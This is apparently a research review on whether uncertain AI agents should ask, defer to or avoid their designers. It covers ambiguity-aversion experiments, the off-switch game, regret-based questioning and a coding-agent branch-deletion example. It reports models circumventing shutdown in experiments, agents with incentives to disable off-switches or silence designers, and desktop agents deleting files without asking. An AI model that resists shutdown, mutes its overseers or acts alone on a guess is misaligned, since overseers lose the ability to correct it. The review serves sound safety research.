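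None of the four ways of handling information matches what most ambiguity-averse people did in both experiments. In theory, the colour and the doubtful message have the same effect, because each turns a bet with known odds into one with unknown odds. The best explanation for the difference in behaviour seems to be that people find a doubtful message easier to ignore. When the Heidelberg participants heard "green", they knew the ball was not a 4, so half their hedge was gone and they had to think about the number of 3s. When the Princeton computer named a colour, the ball could still have been either colour, so a participant could ignore the message and still have a bet on a 50/50 urn.

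The published Heidelberg paper directly supports this, because its result did not recur when the reliability of the information was ambiguous. The difference is still psychological, because a Heidelberg participant could also have ignored the colour she heard and bet with the same 11/21 chance and an extra 50 cents.

The branch example, where the designer's reliability is unknown, is closer to the Princeton experiment. The 62% figure from Heidelberg is therefore poor evidence that people would refuse to consult a designer who might be careless. It is better evidence about whether they would refuse to check a log that truthfully names a branch's creator.

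### When an unclear message is also useful

The Princeton message had no value for an ambiguity-averse person even if she could commit to a plan. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022, *Reacting to ambiguous messages*) tested an ambiguous message that was still useful. Participants guessed a number between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer they came. One message meant that the number was below 50. Two others, X and #, both meant that it was 50 or more. One of these also meant that it was below a cut-off c, and the other that it was above c. A draw from an urn of unknown composition determined which was which.

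A participant who thinks the two codes equally likely should guess 75 after either X or #. A worst-case participant picks the guess that does equally well whichever code is in use, which is about 84 if the cut-off is 96. Kellner and colleagues focused on people who had handled ordinary messages well, and found that the ambiguous code moved their guesses in the predicted direction. Among the ambiguity-averse, a significant part of the shift came from this kind of hedging. Anchoring, the tendency to drift towards an irrelevant number, had an effect of similar size. They found no sign of hedging among the ambiguity-neutral.

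People therefore do not always ignore ambiguous messages. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people ignore only messages that have no value in advance. This would reconcile their result with the Princeton one, but it does not explain the Heidelberg experiment. There, no plan that used the ball's colour guaranteed a better chance than 11/21, so the colour had no value in advance, yet most participants still reacted to it. Doubt about whether the Princeton message was true must therefore matter too, along with its lack of value.

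Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, studied a signal that was always informative but of unclear strength. A first urn held either nine red balls and one black or the reverse, with equal probability. They made a second urn by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to a copy of the first, then drew a ball from it and showed it to the participants. For the control group, they added five balls of each colour. The other group knew only that they had added either none or 45 of each. Drawing a red ball from the second urn raises the probability of red in the first from 0.50 to 0.82 if they added none, but only to 0.53 if they added 45 of each.

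A Bayesian's valuation before the signal must equal the average of her valuations after the two possible signals. Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed the 129 who gave consistent answers. About 50% of the 60 people in the control group came within 2.5 percentage points of this standard, against 32% of the 69 who faced the unclear signal. The average valuation fell after the signal for 20% of the control group and 32% of the unclear-signal group, and rose for 30% and 36%. Unclear signals therefore made more people act as though information were bad for them, though they were still a minority.

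Most people also reacted too weakly to the unclear signal. Compared with someone who thought both versions of the second urn equally likely, most participants were too cautious after good news, and all but five of the 69 were too optimistic after bad news. In the branch example, this would mean reacting too weakly to a designer's "no". Epstein and Halevy point out that an expected-utility maximizer could react this way if she thought the weaker version of the signal more likely.

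Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, found a similar pattern with sources whose accuracy could be high or low. In the standard theory, a person should treat such a source as one of medium accuracy. Participants reacted less than this theory predicts, particularly to good news. Liang also found that stock prices reacted less to earnings forecasts from analysts with no track record.

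### Whether people keep to their plans

Ignoring a harmful answer gives the same result as keeping to a plan, so it would help to know how often people keep to plans in general. Siniscalchi described a trade-off between dynamic consistency and consequentialism, one of which a person has to give up when ambiguity attitudes matter. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that two experiments, one by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort in 2012 and one by Bleichrodt and colleagues, found more support for consequentialism. People mostly judged a bet by what could still happen, even when that meant departing from an earlier preference.

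In the Heidelberg data, 64.3% of participants preferred the same bet before and after learning the colour, but 51.3% of the ambiguity-averse switched, compared with 27.6% of the rest. A worst-case agent that updates every prior should also switch if its range of priors is wide enough, because after "green" the bet on "1 or 2" has a worst case of 5/16 and the bet on "3 or 4" has a worst case of 0. But participants who gave up the bonus were not reliably more likely to switch than those who took it, so inconsistency alone does not explain why they gave it up.

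Georgalos's *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) also asked whether people foresee their later choices. It sorted participants into resolute choosers, sophisticated choosers and naive choosers, who do not foresee that they will depart from their plans. The data ruled out Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants. Of the participants who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

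Sophisticated choosers are the ones who should refuse harmful information, so this fits the Heidelberg result. It is harder to reconcile with the Princeton result, where ambiguity-averse people seemed to act like resolute choosers. They may have disregarded a dubious message without having a plan to keep to. An experiment could test this by offering the same people both kinds of information and asking them for a plan beforehand.

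People also pass up information that would remove ambiguity altogether. *The price for instrumentally valuable information* (Bricet, 2018) reviews experiments on the demand for information. In one, by Trautmann and Zeckhauser, participants chose an urn with known odds over the chance to learn about an ambiguous one, even when they could have learned its contents completely. This supports Li's argument about why ambiguity can last. In other experiments in the review, people paid for information that could not affect their decisions, or bought too little because they were overconfident, so the demand for information depends on more than ambiguity.

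### What this means for building an agent

How often people refuse information is not evidence that refusing is sensible. In Epstein and Halevy's control group, half of the participants departed from Bayes' rule even though they knew all the odds, but nobody would design a machine to do the same. Siniscalchi defends refusal by appealing to the preferences people still have after long reflection. These experiments do not test those preferences, because participants chose once, in a session of 45 minutes or less, without being shown the arguments on either side. A better test would be to explain to the Heidelberg participants that they could bet on "3 or 4" whatever the colour and keep the extra 50 cents, and then count how many still chose box U.

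The participants were also betting for themselves, so a person who gives up 50 cents to avoid uncomfortable odds bears the whole cost. When a coding agent declines to ask, the designer bears the consequences, and the designer may be much less averse to ambiguity than the agent's decision rule implies.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about designers. An agent that infers a designer's goals from the designer's actions, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, needs an accurate model of how people choose. Suppose a designer doesn't read the log of who created each branch. An agent that assumes the designer maximizes expected utility would conclude that the designer thinks the log is useless or not worth the time. The Heidelberg result suggests that the designer might instead be avoiding the log because reading it would make a comfortable decision feel uncertain.

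If designers react to unclear signals like the participants in Epstein and Halevy's or Liang's experiments, they will respond too weakly to warnings from an agent whose accuracy they do not know. For example, a designer who reads "this branch may contain unfinished work" may approve deleting the branch anyway. The agent could reduce this problem by stating how often its past warnings were right. To interpret a designer's "yes", the agent also needs to know how much weight the designer gave its warning.

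## Whether an uncertain agent defers to its designer

An agent that would rather not hear an answer might also want to keep its designer from interfering. The best-known argument against this worry, which rests on the value of information, is that an agent unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a human and a robot that wants whatever is best for her. The robot is considering an action whose value to her, U, it does not know. It moves first and has three options:

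- It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example by disabling its off switch), which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), and on average

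E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The inequality is a case of Good's theorem, because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive, which is all the robot needs to know.

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with an AI assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, Alice agrees with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the losses she avoids by refusing.

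Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's incentive to defer grows as the robot becomes more uncertain about U and shrinks as the expected value of U moves away from 0. A robot certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a rational human and does worse by waiting for one who sometimes errs.

### Designers who make mistakes

Sometimes a robot should not defer. An autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

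σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions track the action's real value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it for no reason.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and of the human's mistakes. They proved that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. In the branch example, these are 0.7, 1, −1, q and q, so the threshold for q is again 0.7. A designer who approves every prompt without reading it is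 always right when deletion is wanted and always wrong otherwise. Deferring to this designer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as deleting without asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a second hotel to show that how accurate the human must be depends heavily on the agent's confidence. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90, so there is a 90% chance that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 in expectation, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her replies are always right. Suppose her reply is wrong with probability ε, because the line garbles it or she misreports what she wants. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

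The same calculation gives a limit on the human's error rate in any such case. Let G be the probability that she wants the action times the expected gain if she does, and let L be the probability that she doesn't want it times the expected loss if she doesn't. If she errs equally often whether or not she wants the action, and the agent would otherwise act, it defers only if her error rate is below L / (G + L).

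| Case | G | L | Error rate above which the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Branch example | 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% |

The second hotel case satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so Rob still values information. Neth explains that deferring gives Alice the decision, whereas learning leaves it with Rob. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her reply and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because Rob books whatever she says. After a refusal there is an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel, but she would lose so much more by missing a hotel she likes than by staying in one she dislikes that booking still has a positive expected value.

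Rob can reasonably overrule a refusal that is probably mistaken, provided Rob's prior is sensible. But the game was meant to protect people from agents with badly specified goals. Neth argues that once replies can mislead, designers have to get the agent's prior right, which is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function. In a higher-stakes example, an agent is confident in a climate plan that would turn the sky permanently orange, and it goes ahead without asking.

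Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified. It had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value for its users, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers recommend giving the robot an accurate degree of uncertainty. This is sound advice, but it does not guarantee deference in the second hotel example, where Rob's confidence could be accurate.

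### When the decision rule matters

Neth also objects that the result assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents with sets of priors, or with a special concern for bad outcomes, sometimes refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it and should have some doubt about its own updating.

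These objections have less force against the original game than they first seem to. When the human never errs, waiting is worth max(U, 0), which is at least as much as either acting or stopping is worth for every value of U. This holds without expected utility theory, and the worst-case rule also ranks waiting at least as high as the alternatives, whatever set of priors the agent has. The agent's doubt about its own updating does not matter either, if the human's decision takes effect without the agent interpreting it.

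The decision rule starts to matter once the human can err. Suppose Rob, considering the second hotel, knows only that ε lies between 0 and 2%. A Bayesian who treats every value in that range as equally likely uses the average, 1%, values deferring at 40.09, and defers. A worst-case agent uses 2%, values deferring at 39.68, and books immediately. The worst-case agent in the branch example prefers deleting to deferring for the same reason.

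Ambiguity about what the designer wants has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent knows that q is 0.9 but knows only that the probability c that deletion is wanted lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Deleting at once has a worst case of 0. Deferring is worth c − 0.1, so its worst case is 0.4. The agent therefore gains 0.4 by deferring, twice as much as a Bayesian with c = 0.7. A builder who wants a worst-case agent to defer should leave it unsure about the designer's goals but give it good evidence of the designer's accuracy.

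### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the AI knows which one it suits. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

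| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she refuses when she has version 1.0, because the code might crash her computer, and agrees when she has 2.0. The average payoff is 1. But she also refuses old-version code that would have worked. The pair does best if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which raises the average to 1.75.

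Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks. If she can see the whole number, the best policy has the AI ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI send a wider range of messages before it acts can also reduce how often it defers, as can narrowing the range of messages the human can send. If the AI can report everything it has observed, however, there is always an optimal policy in which it defers every time.

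In this model, better information or communication never lowers the pair's best achievable payoff. The AI acts alone because it knows something useful that the human does not, not because it is averse to information. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because the payoffs in a model may leave out part of what people want. But if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask, extra information can lead her to worse decisions, and the AI may then do better by keeping her less informed.

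### Costly messages and options the designer cannot compare

In the original game, the robot learns about the human's preferences only from whether she presses the switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let her first send a message containing some of her past choices. From these, the robot estimates how much she values a new option compared with the status quo. It then adopts the new option, keeps the status quo or defers to her. She may be "boundedly rational", meaning she sometimes picks the worse of two similar options.

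Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with a probabilistic estimate of a human's preferences always does best to defer to her if she is fully rational. If she is boundedly rational, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if it is unsure enough relative to her error rate. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. If messages burden the human, a robot with no uncertainty never defers even to a rational one, so they advise people who want to be able to switch a robot off not to penalize it for communicating.

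A human may also have several aims and no settled way of trading them off. The designer might want both a tidy repository and a complete history, and be unable to say whether deleting the branch is better than keeping it. A second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025), models a person who must pick one option anyway. She weighs her aims a little differently each time, so her choices sometimes reverse. She is rational, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret the reversals as random mistakes, and if it is certain of its estimate, it will not defer to her.

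Their remedy is to let people say that they cannot choose, and to let the robot represent several utility functions. They point out that the usual training data for language models rules this out, because annotators must prefer one of two answers. With incomparability allowed, deferring to a rational human is never dominated, meaning no other option is definitely better. This is weaker than the original theorem because, like Bradley and Steele's permissive rule, it allows the agent to defer without requiring it to.

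### Not asking, not heeding and preventing

Benavoli and colleagues treat a robot that does not defer as one that disables its off switch, because a robot that does not defer will carry out its proposal itself. But a coding agent that deletes a branch without asking has not stopped the designer from typing "stop". An agent can fail to seek an answer, ignore one, or prevent one from arriving, and these failures have different causes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, separates the last two by requiring that an agent that can be shut down both comply with a shutdown request and not try to prevent one.

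The table applies this distinction to the branch example. The last column covers an automatic switch that shows the designer each planned deletion and cancels it if the designer objects. The designer's objections are as reliable as their answers, and the agent cannot override them. Leaving the switch on is therefore worth q − 0.3, and disabling it is worth 0.4. For the worst-case agents, q lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

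| Agent | Value of asking | After a "no" | Gain from disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, q = 0.9 | 0.2 | leaves the branch | −0.2 |
| Bayesian, q = 0.6 | 0 | deletes it | 0.1 |
| Worst case, choosing after the answer | −0.2 | leaves the branch | 0.2 |
| Worst case, plan fixed in advance | 0 | deletes it | 0.2 |

The agents that ignore a "no" do so because they think their own guess is better or, in the case of a worst-case agent, that it might be. A negative value of information cannot explain this, because these agents are indifferent to hearing the "no". Only one agent has a reason to avoid asking, and it would obey the answer. Ignoring an instruction may even serve the designer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that acts on a fallible person's inferred preferences can do better for them than one that follows orders literally.

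The negative value of information can also give an agent a reason to stop the designer from speaking. Suppose the designer is about to send an unprompted message about the branch. The agent that would obey it values hearing it at 0.2 and not hearing it at 0.4, so it gains as much by muting the designer as by not asking. This calculation counts only what happens to the branch and ignores any harm from silencing the designer. If the designer minds being muted and the agent's payoffs include that harm, the incentive disappears once the harm exceeds 0.2. Ambiguity about the harm then favours the designer, because an agent that knows only that the harm lies between 0 and 1 assumes the worst and values muting the designer at −0.6.

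The incentive to disable an automatic switch is more common than the incentive to avoid questions. Three of the four agents have it, including a Bayesian agent that would never accept a loss to avoid information. Committing to a plan in advance removes the reason to avoid questions but not the incentive to disable the switch, because the agent cannot plan to ignore a switch that works by itself. The incentive comes from distrust of the designer's judgement, whether the agent thinks the designer is unreliable or only fears that the designer might be.

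Information that the agent values highly can also lead it to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable its switch and then decide from those sources. Suppose the designer's objections are 0.8 reliable, a project record shows their intent with reliability 0.95, and the errors are independent. Leaving the switch on and ignoring the record is worth 0.5. Leaving it on and using the record is worth only about 0.53, because the designer would still cancel some deletions they wanted. Disabling the switch and following the record is worth 0.65.

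Other arguments that agents will resist shutdown do not involve information. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome of continuing to run. Thorstad thinks preferences can be conditional on a request. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when asked.

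The evidence from language models also suggests a cause other than aversion to information. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Asking the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. The models had already received the warning, so they were not avoiding that information, and clearer instructions changed their behaviour.

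The second paper by Benavoli and colleagues builds a conditional preference of this kind into the agent. The agent ranks outcomes first by whether it obeyed the shutdown instruction and only then by how well it did its task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. This works well for getting the agent to obey an instruction, but doesn't fully address whether it would prevent one, because in their model the agent already knows whether the human wants it to shut down. An agent that could keep the instruction from being sent would count as obedient whether or not it did so. If shutting down leaves the task unfinished, the second ranking would then favour blocking the instruction. The agent also needs a preference, ranked above its task, for leaving the designer able to reach it.

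## When to ask the designer, and what to ask

An agent may prefer not to hear its designer's answer because it would obey it. It will still ask when it has a strong enough guarantee that the answer is right. How strong the guarantee must be depends on how confident the agent is and how bad a mistake would be.

### The condition for asking

Suppose an act is worth 1 if the designer wants it and −L if not. The agent gives probability c to the designer wanting it, and knows only that the designer's answers are right with a probability of at least a. Suppose also that c is greater than L(1 − c), so the agent would act if it could not ask. Acting at once is worth c − L(1 − c). Asking and obeying is worth cq − L(1 − c)(1 − q) at reliability q. This rises with q, so its worst case is at q = a. Comparing the two values there gives the same kind of limit as for a human's errors in the off-switch game,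 now applied to the least reliable designer in the agent's range. The agent does at least as well by asking if

a / (1 − a) ≥ c / (L(1 − c))

With c = 0.9 and L = 1, the agent asks only if it is sure that the designer is at least 90% reliable. With L = 4, the minimum falls to about 69%.

As in the branch example, the top of the agent's range for q affects only whether the agent would obey a "no". It would if the odds at that value exceed c / (L(1 − c)). Asking becomes worthwhile when the bottom of the range is high enough. With c = 0.9, L = 4 and a range of 0.5 to 0.9, asking is worth −0.25. If the agent learns that q is at least 0.75, asking is worth about 0.08.

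If L is so large that the agent would leave the branch alone without asking, it never has a reason to refuse an answer, provided the designer's answers are at least as reliable as a coin toss. The prior with the lowest reliability is the worst one both for deleting after a "yes" and for the plan of asking and obeying. The agent therefore uses the same prior before and after it hears the answer, so its two calculations cannot conflict. The table gives the lowest floor on reliability at which the question has any value.

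| Confidence c | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.63 (leaves by default) | 0.90 (leaves by default) |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 (leaves by default) |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

When answers are less reliable than the floor, an agent that leaves by default ignores them and loses nothing, but an agent that acts by default may accept a loss to avoid the question. A builder who can't promise reliable answers can still remove the incentive to avoid the question by making the cautious option the default.

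### Sets of reward functions and sets of priors

The problem also requires the agent to have probabilities for what the designer wants. Suppose the agent instead has only a set R of reward functions that might be the designer's, and every answer is truthful and rules some of them out. Let V(R) be the highest value that any policy guarantees across R.

An answer from the designer cannot lower V. The policy that guarantees V(R) earns at least V(R) under every function in R. An answer narrows R to a subset R′, so the same policy still earns at least V(R) under every function in R′, and therefore V(R′) ≥ V(R).

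This holds after every possible answer, whereas Good's theorem holds only on average over the answers. The two-urn bet was valuable only when averaged over the urns, so learning the urn's name removed that value, whichever urn it was. A guarantee across reward functions doesn't depend on an average, so the designer's answer can't remove it in this way.

The proof works only if the designer's answers are true. An answer that may be wrong rules nothing out, and an agent that treats it as true may discard the correct reward function.

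Worst-case value also gives such an agent little reason to ask. If it knows only that the designer may or may not want the branch deleted, it leaves the branch and guarantees a value of 0. If it asks, the designer may say no, so it still guarantees only 0. Minimax regret does give it a reason to ask. Without an answer, either leaving or deleting the branch may turn out 1 worse than the best choice, and a truthful answer cuts that regret to 0. The same short proof, with largest regret in place of lowest value, shows that an answer never increases the regret.

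### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built a method of questioning on this idea. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. People find it hard to give an exact number for every reward, so the method starts with upper and lower bounds on each. The feasible reward set R contains every reward function within the bounds.

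Write f for how often a policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The policy's value under r is then r·f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The minimax regret of R is

min over f, max over r in R, max over g of (r·g − r·f)

The agent picks a policy f, and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function r and the rival policy g that maximize g's advantage over f. If that advantage is 0.1, no policy can beat f by more than 0.1, whatever the designer's true rewards are.

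Each question has the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. Users don't have to think in numbers, because the question can be posed as a choice between one outcome for certain and a lottery over two others. For the branch, the bounds on the value of deleting it are −1 and 1, so the first question would be whether deletion is worth at least 0, or in other words, whether the designer wants the branch deleted.

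The simplest way to choose the next question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's better method multiplies each interval's width by how often the agent's current policy, or the adversary's, would collect that reward. A reward that neither policy collects cannot change the regret, so the agent doesn't ask about it.

In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the weighted method brought regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and it had found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. Most of the uncertainty remained at the end, when the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% when the agent asked about the widest interval each time. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the agent using the weighted method asked about 12% of the 900 rewards.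 A worst-case agent that chose its questions in the corresponding way asked about 68% and found worse policies.

Regan and Boutilier used simulated users who always answered correctly, and left mistaken answers to later work. Finding a minimax-regret policy is also slow. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all large problems. Their algorithm makes the slowest step, listing every policy that is best under some feasible reward function, orders of magnitude faster.

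### Asking permission for side effects

A designer who states a goal usually leaves out most of what the agent should not disturb while pursuing it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the features of an environment into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. A truthful answer about an unknown feature therefore gives the agent more options if the feature is free and leaves its options unchanged if it is locked.

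In their example, a robot must turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require moving a box or opening a door, and the robot doesn't know whether the user minds. It first works out which features could matter by finding the best route for each combination of permissions. It never needs to ask about a third box or a third door, because the best route never involves them, whatever the user allows.

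The robot may then ask the user one question about at most k features. For each possible question, it finds the set of permissions under which it would most regret not having asked a different question of the same size, then picks the question with the smallest such regret. In 1,500 simulated trials with 10 carpets, this method always matched an exhaustive search and took much less time. A greedy method that adds features to the question step by step did nearly as well for small k but did worse by comparison as k grew.

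The robot's safety doesn't depend on the quality of its questions, because it changes only what it has permission to change. A badly chosen question just wastes the user's attention. Zhang and colleagues also let the robot ask whether it may change something temporarily. It is better to ask about the carpet than about leaving the door open if closing the door afterwards takes only one extra step.

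Sometimes the robot doesn't know of any safe route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions, on average, that will either find one or prove that none exists. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2 and another changes features 1 and 3. The user allows changes to feature 1 with probability 0.5 and to each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Starting with feature 2, which the user is more likely to allow, and asking about feature 3 next if the user refuses, takes 2.24.

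In simulations, the two approximate methods came close to the best possible number of questions. The exact method took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the approximations took far less. The robot uses probabilities only to choose its questions. Even if it is 99% sure that the user won't mind a dirty carpet, it stays off the carpet until it has asked.

Both methods assume that the agent already has a list of features to ask about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes that the agent learn from user feedback, or that people change the environment.

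### Choosing questions by information gain

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018) adds questions to inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the intended one. In its example, Alice is designing an agent to book flights, and she adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight from the ones in front of her. Because none of its mistakes involved an overnight flight, she forgets to penalize overnight flights, and the agent later buys one. Her final reward function shows only which of those first flights she thought best. The agent can learn more by asking her to choose between two reward functions that would each pick a flight she doesn't much like. Her choice reveals how she trades price against flying overnight.

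The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward function)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a yes/no question with equally likely answers and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is large when the agent can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty due to Alice's inconsistency, so the agent doesn't favour questions she would answer at random.

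With simulated designers, well-chosen questions led to much better behaviour in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design. Mindermann and colleagues' agent still learned the true reward functions when they were more complicated than the ones it asked about. But it acts on the average of the reward functions it considers possible, which removes the caution that kept the earlier robot out of the lava. They also acknowledge that the agent cannot learn the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same criterion to asking a person for a whole demonstration of a task, where the agent chooses the starting point.

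*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) restores cautious planning. The agent still chooses questions by information gain, but it judges each state either by the worst reward in a sample of 10 or 100 reward functions, or by the average reward minus the variance times a coefficient of 1 or 100. The agent also collects new environments in batches and asks the same question about each environment in a batch, so it can learn about features it has not seen before.

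An agent that chooses its questions by expected information gain and its acts by a cautious criterion has no incentive to refuse information, because expected information gain is never negative under a single prior and the cautious criterion does not affect whether the agent asks. In Liampas's simulations on 12-by-12 grids, the agent found the true reward function exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. The earlier method, with a single environment, came close after about 50 answers but never found it exactly. When each batch introduced new features, the agent needed about 40 answers. While it was still very unsure, its cautious plans had roughly half the variance of plans that only maximized the average.

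Until the agent was nearly certain of the reward function, its caution led it to take very safe routes with much smaller rewards. Such an agent may ignore its goal and stay where it is sure of the reward, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". With a high enough penalty on variance, it could prefer a harmful act whose reward it was certain about. The mildest setting, which subtracts the variance once, worked best.

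The branch example shows why. The table shows what each kind of planner does after a given number of "yes" answers from a designer known to be 90% reliable, assuming the designer's mistakes are independent. For the planners that use samples, the figures are the probability that every sampled reward function favours deletion.

| Planner | No answer yet | One "yes" | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
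| Average reward | deletes | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| Average minus variance | leaves | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| Average minus 100 times variance | leaves | leaves | leaves | deletes |
| Worst of 10 samples | 3% | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| Worst of 100 samples | 0% | 1% | 59% | 94% |

Information gain does not reflect any of this. After two "yes" answers, a third would gain the agent only about 0.01 bits, so an agent maximizing information gain would ask almost any other question instead, even though the planner with the heavy penalty is one answer away from deleting the branch. Information gain can also be positive when asking has no value. An agent that knows its designer is 0.7 reliable gains 0.10 bits by asking about the branch, but an expected-utility agent would do no better by asking. Nor does information gain depend on the stakes. A perfectly reliable answer about the branch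 gains 0.88 bits, while one about whether to list files alphabetically gains a full bit if the agent has no idea which the designer prefers, so the agent asks about the list first.

Regan and Boutilier's agent would not make these mistakes, because it asks only about rewards that could change its plan. But it needs truthful answers, whereas an agent that chooses questions by information gain can handle a designer who sometimes errs, if it knows how often.

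### When current agents ask and when they assume

Language-model agents mostly work without any of this machinery, and they often act on a guess. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that operate a desktop computer, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. In one of the 30 tasks with ambiguous instructions, the user asks the agent to run "a script" in the current folder that tidies up files, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted everything.

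On average, the models showed this tendency in 80.8% of all 90 tasks. In the ambiguous tasks, they showed it 74.0% of the time and carried out the unwanted action 42.6% of the time. The share of ambiguous tasks in which a model showed the tendency ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the models to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate across all tasks from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4, and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. These figures overstate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

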